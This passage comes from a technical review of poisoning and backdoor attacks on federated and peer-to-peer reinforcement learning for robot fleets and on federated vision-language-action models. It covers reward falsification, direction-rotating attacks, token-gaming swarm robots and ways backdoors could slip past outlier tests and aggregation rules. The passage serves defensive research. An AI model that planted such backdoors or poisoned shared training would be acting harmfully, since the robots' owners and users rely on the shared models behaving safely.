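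The sum in square brackets is the change to the weights that would make the actions $a_h^k$ of run $k$ more likely in the situations $s_h^k$ where the agent took them. $R_k$ is the total reward of that run, with later rewards counting slightly less, and $b$ is a constant. The more reward a run earns, the more the update therefore favors its actions.

### Why honest agents look irregular

Suppose a robot turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, and earns 10 for left and 9 for right. A single weight controls the choice, and raising it makes left more likely. With $b = 0$, each left turn contributes +5 to the update and each right turn −4.5. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours left. But if each agent tries the junction 16 times, about 40% of honest agents will turn left seven times or fewer. Their updates will be negative and push the shared policy the wrong way, even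 though all the agents face the same junction.

An attacker who swaps the two rewards sends −0.25 on average. A single agent's update has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the server can learn almost nothing from one round about which agent is the attacker. If every agent used $b = 9.5$ instead, every honest agent would send exactly +0.25 and the attacker exactly −0.25. In real tasks, no constant removes all the noise, but methods that reduce it speed up learning and make attackers easier to spot. Fang and colleagues set $b$ to zero in their experiments.

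Collecting evidence over many rounds also helps. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) tried this on a simulated lunar lander. Their filter caught about 98% of malicious updates but also rejected 23 to 32% of honest ones.

Reinforcement learning also lets an attacker influence what honest agents experience. In imitation learning, honest agents' recordings stay the same whatever the attacker does, but when agents learn from reward, the shared policy determines where they go next. If an attacker trains the policy to avoid the kitchen, honest household robots will visit it less often and collect fewer of the rewards that would correct the mistake.

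### Falsifying rewards

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who controls a few agents and alters what they observe during training. The attacker knows only those agents' experience and the shared model. In their example, the attacker buys a device that takes part in the federation and feeds false signals to its sensors.

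Their main attack changes only the rewards:

$$\hat r = r - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert \nabla_r J\rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the list of true rewards from the agent's experience and $J$ is the objective the agent tries to increase. The gradient $\nabla_r J$ shows which rewards affect the objective most, and $\epsilon$ limits the total change. Over 300 steps with $\epsilon = 1$, spreading the change evenly would alter each reward by only about 0.06. The agent then trains normally on the false rewards and sends the result.

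Many methods also train a *critic*, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. In these *actor-critic* methods, the policy learns from the critic's predictions, and the agents send both networks to the server. An attacker who corrupts his only critic can no longer rely on it to judge which rewards matter. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the attacker two critics. He trains the public critic on false rewards and sends it to the server, and he trains the private one on true rewards and uses it to help choose the next falsification. This worked better than using a single critic for both purposes.

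They tested the attack under plain averaging for 200 rounds. The tasks included Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, Lunar Lander, and simulated bodies that learn to hop or run. With $\epsilon = 1$, one attacker could spoil a federation of three or four agents, depending on the task. The damage was obvious on Cart Pole and much less clear on Inverted Pendulum, a similar balancing task with continuously adjustable force. On Cart Pole, the share of attackers needed stayed about the same as the federation grew from 4 to 100 agents. If one in four were also enough in FedVLN, an attacker would need about 15 of its 61 houses.

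With $\epsilon = 100$, a single attacker could spoil a federation of 100. But if the attacker spread the changes evenly over 300 steps, each reward would change by almost 6, and Cart Pole gives a reward of only 1 per step. Trusted software on the robot could reject such values.

Fang and colleagues leave out attacks on rewards and environments because they consider such attacks often impractical. How practical they are depends on where the reward comes from. To use the formula above, an attacker needs write access to the stored rewards, which a false sensor signal doesn't provide. But an owner who rates the robot by pressing a button can falsify its rewards without breaking into anything.

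### Weighting agents by performance

Ma and colleagues also proposed a defence. The server runs each agent's policy, measures its average reward $\bar r_i$, and gives it the weight

$$c_i = \frac{\bar r_i}{\sum_j \bar r_j}$$

If three honest policies score 100 and a poisoned one scores 20, the defence cuts the poisoned policy's weight from 25% to about 6%. In tests with two agents, one of them malicious, the defence raised the reward but not to the level of clean training. It remained weak on HalfCheetah, a running task.

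When scores are negative, the formula gives worse policies more weight. For example, policies that score −100 and −300 get weights of 25% and 75%. HalfCheetah gives negative rewards for moving backwards, which may partly explain why the defence did badly there. The server also needs a simulator or a spare robot to test every policy, and a backdoored policy that behaves well without its trigger would keep its full weight.

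### FedPG-BR and an attack on direction

*FedPG-BR*, which Fan and colleagues designed for federated reinforcement learning in 2021, examines the updates instead. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the server finds the median of the updates, treating each one as a whole, then keeps those close to it in direction and length and averages them. The server then collects some runs of its own and uses them to reduce the noise in the average.

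In highway simulations by Zhang and colleagues, using the server's own runs to reduce noise helped even without attackers, raising the share of tests without a collision from 81–85% to 100% under four aggregation rules. But the server needs its own source of experience. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, argue that this could leak private data, and that FedPG-BR's guarantee rests on an assumption nobody can check in practice. Under that guarantee, having eight times as many agents would cut the data each one needs by a factor of only four, even without attackers.

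Fang and colleagues then found a way past FedPG-BR. Earlier attacks moved the combined update as far as possible from its honest value, but distance can be harmless. If the honest result is (1, 0), an attack that turns it into (2, 0) moves it by 1 without changing its direction. Turning it into (0.6, 0.8) moves it by only 0.89, but rotates it by 53 degrees. Their *Normalized attack* maximises this rotation. If $A$ is the combined update without the attack and $\hat A$ the one with it, the attacker tries to maximise

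$$\Big\lVert \frac{A}{\lVert A\rVert} - \frac{\hat A}{\lVert\hat A\rVert}\Big\rVert = 2\sin\frac{\varphi}{2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. The attacker searches for the direction of the malicious updates and then for their length, and checks each candidate by simulating the server's rule. He therefore has to know that rule. In most of the experiments, he also saw every honest update.

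Nine of the 30 agents were malicious. The highest possible reward is 500 on Cart Pole and 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum. Fang and colleagues show most results only as plots, but give these figures for a single shared policy:

| Rule | Task | Attack | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Lunar Lander | Normalized | 219.3 | −33.3 |
| FedPG-BR | Cart Pole | Normalized | 500 | 101.4 |
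| FedPG-BR | Cart Pole | Normalized, honest updates hidden | 500 | 242.6 |
| Trimmed mean | Inverted Pendulum | Random actions | – | 152.7 |

FedPG-BR withstood the four older attacks in the comparison, and only the Normalized attack substantially damaged it on all three tasks. On Cart Pole, the geometric median and the clustering defence FLAME each failed against at least one attack. The Normalized attack is untargeted, and the policies are tiny. The Cart Pole network has two hidden layers of 16 units and fewer than 400 weights.

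Zhang and colleagues saw similar failures in a highway simulation when attackers knew all the updates. Under three untargeted attacks, cars trained with FedAvg, the median, the trimmed mean or Krum avoided a collision in only 7 to 14% of tests, except that the trimmed mean scored 100% against one of the attacks. The median had stopped all three backdoors in the same simulation, so a rule that stops backdoors may not stop an attacker who just wants to cause crashes.

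### Splitting the agents into groups that vote

Fang and colleagues defend against these attacks by training several policies instead of a single shared one. The server divides the agents into $K$ fixed groups, for instance by hashing their identification numbers, and each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule. Every agent then carries all $K$ policies. If it chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one that the most policies select. If its actions are continuous, it takes the geometric median of the $K$ outputs.

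A malicious agent can corrupt only its own group's policy, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that without an attack, seven of nine groups would choose action A and two would choose B. Two malicious agents in different A groups could change the vote to 5–4, and A would still win. Three could make it 4–5. In general, if $v_A$ groups choose the leading action and $v_B$ the runner-up, the result is safe against

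$$n' = \Big\lfloor \frac{v_A - v_B - t}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

malicious agents, where $t$ is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For the 7–2 vote this gives two in either case. The argument also works in reverse. An operator who observes a 7–2 vote knows that two malicious agents could not have changed the winner.

Unlike guarantees about average loss or reward, this guarantee covers backdoors, because it applies to each situation separately, including those that contain a trigger. If seven of nine groups would have walked past a striped umbrella, two malicious houses can't make the robot stop there, no matter how they trained. The groups must be independent, though, because a visual encoder that they had all trained together could carry the backdoor into every policy.

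For continuous actions, the guarantee is looser. It limits the change in the chosen action to

$$\frac{2w\,(K-n')}{K-2n'}$$

where $n'$ is now the actual number of malicious agents and $w$ is the largest distance between any group's suggestion and the chosen action before the attack. With five groups and two malicious agents, the limit is $6w$. If the groups' steering angles lay within 5 degrees of the chosen one, an attack could in theory shift it by 30 degrees.

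Each policy also has less experience to learn from. With 30 agents in five groups, each policy learns from only six agents. Tolerating five malicious houses among FedVLN's 61 would take eleven groups, even if the vote were unanimous. Each policy would then learn from five or six houses, and every robot would have to run eleven policies at each step.

### Where the tests exceed the guarantee

The ensemble did very well in experiments by Fang and colleagues. With FedPG-BR inside each group, the Cart Pole reward under the Normalized attack returned to 500. With the trimmed mean instead, the Inverted Pendulum reward under random actions rose from 152.7 to 1,000. On Cart Pole, the defence still worked when 40% of the agents were malicious.

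The protection in these tests must have come largely from the robust rules inside the groups, which would also explain why the ensemble still failed when the groups used plain averaging. With five groups, the voting guarantee holds for at most two malicious agents, and the tests used nine or more. If nine attackers fall at random into five groups of six, three or more groups will almost certainly contain at least one.

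Zheng and Chen later tested a different untargeted attack with ten malicious agents out of 30, two in each of five groups. The table gives the average reward lost, first for a single policy and then for the ensemble. In the Acrobot task, a two-link arm has to swing itself upwards.

| Rule | Lunar Lander | Acrobot | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −57 / 80 | 351 / 121 | 2 / 3 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 / 219 | 71 / 195 | 114 / 111 |
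| Median | 434 / 176 | 285 / 151 | 43 / 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 / 174 | 313 / 324 | 6 / 66 |

The ensemble reduced the loss in only seven of the twelve cases, though it helped the median on every task. Each figure is an average of three runs that often differed widely. The trimmed mean's loss of 66 on Cart Pole, for example, is the average of runs that lost 184, 0 and 15. The negative figure means the agents did better with the attack than without it, which is another sign of noise. These results don't contradict the voting guarantee, because every group contained attackers.

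An operator could also try to prevent agents from being compromised. Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, ask which clients to protect on a limited budget when the attacker can partly observe which ones are protected. They report better results than random selection on Cart Pole and two tasks in which simulated bodies walk or run. This defense suits a fleet whose robots an outsider might hack, but not one in which the owner is the attacker.

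### What convergence theory adds

Ganesh and colleagues proved that federated reinforcement learning can approach the best possible reward when fewer than half of the agents are malicious, apart from an error that depends on how flexible the policy network is. In their method, each agent carries over part of its earlier updates to reduce noise, and the server combines the results with a robust rule. To come within $\epsilon$ of the limit with the best rules, each of $N$ agents, $f$ of them malicious, needs an amount of experience proportional to

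$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{f^2}{N^2}\Big)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For ten honest agents, the bracket is 0.10. If three of the ten are malicious, it is 0.19, so each agent needs nearly twice as much experience. For 100 agents with 30 malicious, it is still 0.10. A larger fleet therefore speeds up learning much less if the attackers' share stays the same.

With Krum, the median or the geometric median, the proven bound on experience per agent doesn't keep shrinking as more honest agents join. The bound is better for *minimum-diameter averaging*, which considers every subset of $N - f$ updates and averages the subset whose two most distant members are closest together. This is impractical for large federations, but with ten agents and three attackers the server has only 120 subsets to check. Ganesh and colleagues also count the trimmed mean among the best rules,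 but for a neural network its bound contains an extra factor. With three attackers among ten agents, this factor makes the attackers' contribution to the bound seven times as large as under minimum-diameter averaging.

In tests with three malicious agents out of ten, minimum-diameter averaging reached the top reward on Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum under all three attacks. Several other aggregation rules did not reach it on Inverted Pendulum. Agents that acted at random were harder to filter out than the other attackers, because they corrupted only their own experience and then computed their updates from it correctly.

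The proof assumes that all agents practise in identical copies of one environment. Honest agents' updates then differ only by chance, and these differences average out over time. Homes differ permanently, so a fleet of household robots would still face the lower limit on error that differences between honest agents create.

*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also deals with agents that lie about how much data they have, in problems with a small, finite set of situations. If up to three of twelve agents may be malicious, the server lowers the six largest claimed data counts to match the seventh largest. It then computes a range of plausible values from each agent's report and averages the largest set of reports whose ranges all overlap. An attacker gains little by claiming a million runs, but an honest agent that has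 a million gets no credit for most of them. A robot with a camera faces too many situations for this method to work directly.

### Backdoors in policies that learn from reward

Most of this work concerns attackers who want the policy to fail everywhere. Fang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to later research. Ma and colleagues tested a targeted attack, but it has no trigger and makes the policy favor one fixed action in every situation. The closest federated evidence on triggered backdoors therefore comes from the highway backdoors and the Navigation as Wish attack, which changes rewards as well as demonstrated actions.

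Studies of single agents describe other kinds of triggers. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that appear at one step from sequences that span several. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the trigger is a short series of moves by an opponent. The attacker trains the victim to play normally until the opponent makes these moves, and then to fail, ideally long after they have ended. On a road, a nearby car might activate such a backdoor by braking in a certain rhythm. Each camera image would look ordinary, so a filter that checks images one at a time would not detect the trigger.

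These attacks on federated policies all took place in simulation. Zhang and colleagues came closest to real conditions, using a highway model based on drone recordings of traffic near Baltimore. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) covers backdoors among agents that learn from reward without a central server.

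## What protects robots that train without a central server?

A fleet can also train with no server at all. In *peer-to-peer* training, each robot trains its own copy of the model, exchanges copies with the robots it can reach, and averages them:

$$w_i \leftarrow a_{ii}\,\tilde w_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij}\,\tilde w_j$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is robot $i$'s model after local training, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours in the network, and the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. Over many exchanges, what each robot learns spreads through the fleet. Owners no longer have to trust the company that runs the server, and a broken or hacked server cannot stop or corrupt the training.

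Without a central server, no participant sees all the updates. A robot with three neighbours can compare its own model with only three others, and two of those may be malicious even if attackers are rare in the fleet.

A malicious robot can also send different values to different neighbours. Suppose robots A and B both have the value 1 for some weight, and their shared neighbour sends 4 to A and −2 to B. If A and B each average three values (their own, the other's and the neighbour's), A moves to 2 and B to 0. The average of A and B is still 1, but their models have begun to diverge, and averaging works badly when networks differ too much.

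### Position in the network

Under FedAvg, each of twelve equally weighted clients supplies a twelfth of the average. Suppose instead that twelve robots form a star, in which eleven outer robots exchange models only with a hub. Each outer robot averages its own model with the hub's, so a malicious hub supplies half of every other robot's next model. A malicious outer robot supplies a twelfth of the hub's model and affects the other outer robots only through the hub.

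*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) tests this effect on several types of network. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many connections and most robots or computers have few, were the most vulnerable. Compromising the hubs produced a particularly strong backdoor. The attack still worked when the attacker could see only 20% of the network, and the backdoor was stronger when the attacker also caused network failures that made honest updates go missing.

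### Clipped gossip

The basic defence, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022), adapts centred clipping to peer-to-peer training. Each robot uses its own model as the centre and limits how far any neighbour's model may lie from it:

$$w_i \leftarrow \tilde w_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij}\,(\tilde w_j - \tilde w_i)\cdot\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \tilde w_j - \tilde w_i\rVert}\Big)$$

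For example, a robot might hold a value of 1.0 for a weight while its honest neighbours send 0.9 and 1.2 and an attacker sends 5.0. A plain average of the four is 2.03. With $\tau = 0.3$, the attacker's value counts as 1.3 and the result is 1.1. The attacker also gains less by sending different values to different neighbours, since it can move each of them by at most 0.075 per exchange.

The limit $\tau$ is hard to choose, as it is for centred clipping on a server. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the rule given for setting this sensitive limit requires knowing which neighbours are malicious, which the robot does not know.

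The 2023 backdoor study proposes two limits, one on the updates a robot receives from its neighbours and one on its own model. It reports that the two together effectively prevent backdoors.

### A swarm that keeps its models on a blockchain

Robots can also agree on a single shared model without a server. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) uses a *blockchain*, a record that every robot stores and extends by common rules, so that all the copies end up the same. A *smart contract*, a program that every robot runs on this record, replaces the server. A malicious robot cannot give different models to different neighbours, because they all read the same submission.

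The swarm consisted of 15 small wheeled robots, simulated in a 5-by-5-metre arena with ten obstacles. They could communicate over at most 2.5 metres. Each robot recorded how the robots around it moved and learned to predict their paths, using a network with 2,848 weights. Training worked as follows:

1. Every 100 seconds, a robot fetches the latest shared model and trains it on its own recent recordings.
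2. It submits the result together with a deposit of 5 tokens. Each robot starts with 21 tokens and drops out if it has fewer than 5 left, so an attacker cannot gain influence by inventing any number of extra robots.
3. The contract calculates how much the submission differs from the shared model, averaged over all the weights. Honest submissions differed by about 0.01 in a pilot study. If the difference exceeds 0.05, the contract rejects the model and keeps the deposit.
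4. When seven models have passed, the contract ranks them, shares out their deposits and averages the models with the FedAvg formula.

The ranking rewards typical submissions. The model with the median distance from the shared model comes first, and the others follow in order of how close their distances are to that median. Of the seven robots, the top five gain tokens and the bottom two lose some. If all seven trained on the same number of samples, each of the top five gets back 6 tokens and each of the bottom two gets back 2.5.

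At least one robot therefore loses tokens in every round, even if all the robots are honest. An honest robot in unusual surroundings that finished in the bottom two for seven rounds in a row would have only 3.5 tokens left and be excluded from the training. The filters that servers use can also reject honest robots in unusual houses.

The number of samples a robot reports also affects both its tokens and its model's weight in the average, and Pacheco and colleagues describe no check on that number. A malicious robot that reached the top five and claimed a million samples would collect nearly the whole reward, and the average would be almost identical to its model. If it finished in the bottom two, the same claim would increase its losses.

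### Three, four and five malicious robots

Without these protections, a single faulty robot that sent random weights kept the shared model from converging. The outlier test rejected nearly all models with random weights, and even seven faulty robots made little difference to the shared model's error. Training took longer because fewer robots could supply the seven acceptable models needed for each round.

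The "malicious" robots in the next experiment tried to slow down learning by sending back the shared model unchanged, which always passes the outlier test. The ranking took tokens from these robots when there were up to three of them. With four, they were no longer certain to lose tokens, and with five or more, they were likely to gain them. The model still converged in every case, but more slowly and with a higher final error as the number of attackers grew.

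Pacheco and colleagues attribute the failure to rounds in which malicious robots happen to hold four of the seven places. If places were assigned at random, though, five attackers would have such a majority in only 10% of rounds. Three attackers in a round may be enough to distort the ranking. If three attackers submit unchanged models, which have a distance of zero, and the four honest robots have distances of 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 and 0.020, the median is 0.008. Each attacker is 0.008 from the median, while the honest robot at 0.020 is 0.012 from it and ranks last. Only one attacker loses tokens, and the other two gain some. With random assignment, 8% of rounds would include three or more attackers if the swarm contained three, 23% if it contained four and 43% if it contained five.

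### Robots that learn to please the ranking

Pacheco and colleagues then designed a "smart" attacker that earns tokens without collecting data or training. It measures how much the shared model's weights changed on average in the last round, which we can call $\Delta$, and adds a random amount to each weight of the current model:

$$w_{\text{sent}} = w + 2r\Delta, \qquad r \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

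The added amount is $\Delta$ on average, so the submission is about as far from the shared model as an honest one would be. The formula increases every weight, regardless of what the swarm needs to learn. The ranking doesn't detect this because it compares distances, not directions.

Smart attackers consistently gained more tokens than honest robots, especially when there were three or more attackers. The attackers slowed training about as much as the robots that returned the model unchanged. Once they held most of the tokens, they could switch to manipulating the model together, but the experiments did not test this.

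### Learning from reward without a server

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) introduces DecByzPG, a method that needs no shared record. Each agent acts as its own server, collecting policy updates from all the others, combining them with a robust rule and changing its own policy. Attackers can send different updates to different agents, which would make the honest agents' policies drift apart. To bring the policies back together, the agents exchange them several times at the end of each round.

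Because of this agreement step, DecByzPG tolerates fewer attackers than a method with a central server. It requires fewer than a quarter of the agents to be malicious, while a server with a suitable robust rule can cope with any number below half. The server then sends every agent the same policy.

A worst-case calculation shows where the quarter comes from. Suppose $f$ of $K$ agents are malicious and no two honest policies are further apart than $D$. Each agent applies minimum-diameter averaging, which keeps the $K-f$ policies that lie closest together. The honest policies form one such group, so the group it chooses is never wider than $D$. Two honest agents, A and B, may still choose different groups. At worst, each group contains all $f$ attackers and leaves out $f$ honest agents, a different $f$ in each case:

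- The groups have $K-3f$ honest policies in common, which cause no difference between the averages.
- Another $f$ honest policies in A's group differ from those in B's by at most $D$ each.
- The attackers may have sent A and B different policies. Each of these lies within $D$ of the honest policies that both groups contain, so the two versions are at most $2D$ apart.

After the exchange, A and B therefore differ by at most

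$$\frac{fD + 2fD}{K-f} = \frac{3f}{K-f}\,D$$

This bound is smaller than $D$ only if $K > 4f$. With three attackers among 13 agents, each exchange reduces the largest possible gap to 90% of its previous value. If there are only 12 agents, the bound stays at $D$, and the exchange may not bring the agents any closer.

If 15 of FedVLN's 61 houses were attackers, each agent would have to check about 70 trillion groups. A faster version averages the policies closest to the agent's own, but it works only if no more than a fifth of the agents are attackers.

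Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG with 13 agents, three of them malicious, on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The attackers acted at random, sent large amounts of noise, or chose updates that cancelled out the honest ones. DecByzPG did nearly as well as unprotected training did when there were no attackers, and better than an agent that learned alone. However, if attackers make up a fixed share of the fleet, the proven bound on the experience each agent needs does not keep shrinking as the fleet grows. For high precision, this bound is worse than the one for a single agent that uses the same noise-reduction method.

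The guarantee also assumes that all agents train in identical environments and can message one another directly. It still holds if an agent is malicious in one round and honest in the next, provided the attacker has not altered the policy stored on that agent. Malware on a robot could easily alter that policy.

### Checking messages through shared neighbours

In most networks, each robot can communicate with only some of the others. Earlier defences let each agent discard extreme values from its neighbours, and many require the network to be *robust*, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with enough neighbours outside that group. Withstanding one attacker requires three such neighbours. Checking every pair of groups takes 28,501 comparisons for ten agents and about $6 \times 10^{28}$ for 61, and no known method is fast for all networks.

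These defences also bring the agents only close to the result they would reach without an attack. When each agent's reward is private and one agent lies about its own, it is impossible in general to learn the best policy for the team. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) get an exact result by assuming that all agents are honest and that attackers can only alter or block messages between them. They extend the method to larger problems in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agents keep their own policies and share only their estimates of how well the team is doing.

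Each agent sends its estimates to its neighbours, which pass them on to their own neighbours. An agent accepts another's estimates only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes. If an attacker can corrupt one message at a time, two matching copies are enough, because he can forge only one.

The network must then meet two conditions. First, any two agents must have either no short routes between them or at least three, where a short route is a direct link or a path through one shared neighbour. Second, the pairs with at least three short routes must link the whole team. If a pair had only one or two, an attacker could block messages between them in one direction only, and one agent's rewards would count for more than another's. A computer can check both conditions quickly, even for large fleets.

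One way to build such a network is to choose three core agents and connect each to every other agent. For ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible links. The Q-learning version needed seven core agents and 42 links, though it also allowed a somewhat stronger attacker.

In simulations, ten agents using the new method learned to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker corrupted one or two messages per step. They earned the same reward as agents that nobody attacked, and more than agents using either of two earlier defences. In the Q-learning test, ten agents had to pick the cheapest pair of robots for each of six tasks. The new method found the cheapest pair for every task, while an earlier defence chose the wrong pair for four.

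A core of this kind would be hard to maintain among moving robots. In Pacheco and colleagues' arena, even a robot at the centre would be 3.5 metres from the corners, beyond its radio range. The core agents are also hubs, which are the best place from which to plant a backdoor. Lee and Panagou exclude that danger by assuming that every agent is honest. If a robot were poisoned, their method would accept its estimates, since all copies of them would match.

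### Backdoors and physical robots

Of these defences, only the one with two clipping limits was designed and tested against backdoors. The others were tested against attackers that interfered with learning by sending noise, stale models, cancelling updates or obviously false numbers.

The swarm's outlier test can miss a backdoor because it limits only the average change per weight. The limit is 0.05 across 2,848 weights, or 142 in total, and an attacker could put all of that into a single weight and still pass. To rank well too, the attacker would need a typical average change of about 0.01, or 28 in total. Half of that could go to ordinary training and the other half to the few weights that store the backdoor. Clipped gossip has a similar weakness, because it leaves a neighbour's model unchanged if that model is within $\tau$ of the robot's own.

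Pacheco, Jordan, Lee and their colleagues all worked in simulators, and the backdoor study deals with peer-to-peer networks in general. Pacheco and colleagues came closest to real hardware by simulating the Pi-puck, an existing robot that earlier researchers had shown can run the same blockchain software. Each submission added about 16.7 kilobytes to the record that every robot stores. At the same number of bytes per weight, each submission of an adapter with ten million weights would add 59 megabytes, and about 270 submissions would fill the robot's 16-gigabyte memory card. Fifteen robots that each submit every 100 seconds would fill it in half an hour.

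## Are today's robot foundation models exposed?

Vision-language-action (VLA) models can have billions of weights, compared with 2,848 in the network shared by the robots in Pacheco and colleagues' swarm. Since 2025, several groups have used federated learning to train VLA models. Others have planted backdoors in centrally trained VLA models, in one case with a single poisoned recording. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a federated VLA model, so any estimate of the danger has to combine these two lines of work. The closest federated experiment is still the navigation attack by Zhang and colleagues, whose agents used far smaller models.

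### What the clients send

Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe *FedVLA* as the first federated framework for VLA models. Clients share only the trunk, the middle part of the network, and keep their own versions of the parts that take in data and output actions. The trunk is a *mixture of experts*, meaning it contains several small networks, the experts, and activates only some of them for each piece of input. Each client sends the server its trunk weights and a count of how often it used each expert.

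*ForgeVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model with 3.9 billion weights. Clients train 128 million of them, which make up an adapter for the part that handles images and language, and the whole part that produces actions. Working robots often log images and movements but no instructions, so the server trains a classifier on public data, and each client uses it to assign every recording an instruction from a fixed list. Clients send the server their updates and, for each task, the average of the model's internal representation. The server combines these averages into reference points that guide all clients' next round of training.

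In *ROBOFL*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that also predicts what the cameras will see next. Each client trains one LoRA adapter on its own family of tasks. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which have far fewer weights to train. The client uploads its adapter and some small action layers, about 41 million weights in all.

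The success rates in the table are comparable only within a column, because they come from a real arm for FedVLA, the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Goal for ForgeVLA, and 50 simulated tasks for RoboFL.

| | FedVLA | ForgeVLA | RoboFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 4 | 10 | 4 or 8 |
| How the server combines updates | Average that favours clients with similar expert use | Optimisation that tries to preserve every client's update | Each adapter becomes an expert, which the server trains further and then merges with the rest |
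| Success with plain averaging | 53.3% | 28.8% | 78.9% |
| Success with the new method | 63.3% | 55.2% | 83.1% |
| Success with central training | 63.4% | 75.8% | 81.6% |

None of the three papers considers malicious clients. Zhou and colleagues assume a server that follows the rules but may try to learn private information. The clients were portions of the researchers' own data, and all of them took part in every round, so an attacker in such a federation could act in every round.

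### How much of one client's change gets through?

FedVLA weights client $i$ in each layer by how closely its expert counts $v_i$ match everyone's:

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_j s_{kj}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The server cannot check the counts. Suppose three honest clients each use a different expert 100 times, and an attacker claims to have used all three 100 times each. The attacker's similarity to each honest client is 0.58, while the honest clients' similarity to one another is zero. The attacker's weight rises from 25% to 37%, and each honest client's falls to 21%. Honest clients in a real federation would share some experts, so the attacker would gain less. Keeping the input and output parts local gives some protection, because a backdoor in the trunk would have to work with parts that other clients trained.

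ForgeVLA's rule could help an attacker without any lying. When clients learn different tasks, a plain average shrinks what each one learned, so the server looks for a combined change $D$ that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{D\cdot\Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}-1\Big)^2 + \alpha\,\Big\lVert D-\sum_k w_k\Delta_k\Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is zero if $D$ contains every client's update $\Delta_k$ at full strength. The second keeps $D$ close to the FedAvg result, and Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the updates all have length $G$ and are at right angles to one another, each enters the shared model at the strength

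$$c = \frac{w\,(1+\alpha G^2)}{w+\alpha G^2}$$

where $w$ is 1/10 for ten equal clients. If local training moved each of the 128 million weights by 0.0001, $G$ would be about 1.1 and $c$ about 0.49, nearly five times the strength under FedAvg. If it moved them by 0.001, $c$ would be only 0.11. A malicious update gets less of this boost when most of it resembles what other clients send. But the rule exists to preserve what only one client has learned, and a backdoor fits that description.

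An attacker could also manipulate the averages for each task, which serve as reference points in training. On LIBERO-Goal, each of the ten clients holds three of the ten tasks, so about three clients contribute to each average. A malicious client would supply roughly a third of the average for each of its tasks. When the other clients train, they pull their representations of the same task towards that average and push those of other tasks away from it.

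RoboFL copies each client's adapter into a fixed place among the server's experts instead of averaging the adapters when they arrive. The server trains the experts together with a router that chooses between them, using its own data. It then merges the experts into one global adapter and sends each client an equal blend of this adapter and the client's own expert. With eight equally weighted experts, the attacker's adapter makes up a sixteenth of another client's new adapter, compared with an eighth under averaging.

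Blending slows a backdoor but doesn't stop it. In the single-weight model of a backdoor, if honest training pulls the weight back by 1% each round, the weight settles at 0.87 in RoboFL and 0.93 with plain averaging. If honest training pulls it back by 10%, it settles at 0.40 and 0.59, respectively. These figures leave out the server's own training, which should pull the weight back further.

The merging step could also remove a weak backdoor by accident. Eight adapters of rank 16 can combine into a change of rank 128, but RoboFL keeps only the 16 strongest directions in each matrix, so it could discard a weak change that only one client made. An attacker could respond by scaling up the weights in its adapter, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues describe no limit on how large those weights can be.

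### Would the usual filters work here?

Robust rules such as Krum measure distances between updates, and these distances can be misleading when the updates are adapters. Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, and one client sends $B = 2$ and $A = 3$ while another sends $B = -2$ and $A = -3$. Both updates change the model by 6, but their numbers have opposite signs, and averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives a change of 0. A server should therefore compare the products $BA$, as RoboFL does when it merges experts.

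The differences between honest clients are a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues varied how many of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks each client held. FedAvg succeeded 93.2% of the time when each client held all ten, 17.6% with three, and 0.8% with one. Clients in RoboFL and FedVLA share no tasks. A filter that favours typical updates would have little basis for identifying them there, and could easily exclude the only client trained to open a drawer.

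Limiting how far a client may move from the global model could also reduce task success. Zhou and colleagues tested FedProx, which penalises this distance during local training. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 28.0% without the penalty to 11.2% with a weak one and 4.2% with a strong one. Clipping on the server works differently and might do less damage, but nobody has measured its effect on these models' success rates. Replacing FedVLA's special aggregation rule with plain averaging, while keeping the experts, cut success on the real arm from 63.3% to 26.7%. Replacing the rule with a median might reduce success as much.

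FLTrust needs data on the server to compute a reference update, and RoboFL's server has some. But these data cover seven of the 50 tasks, and no client trains on the same seven, so honest updates may point away from the reference. SABRE-FL's check on image embeddings requires a fixed encoder, but ForgeVLA's clients adapt theirs.

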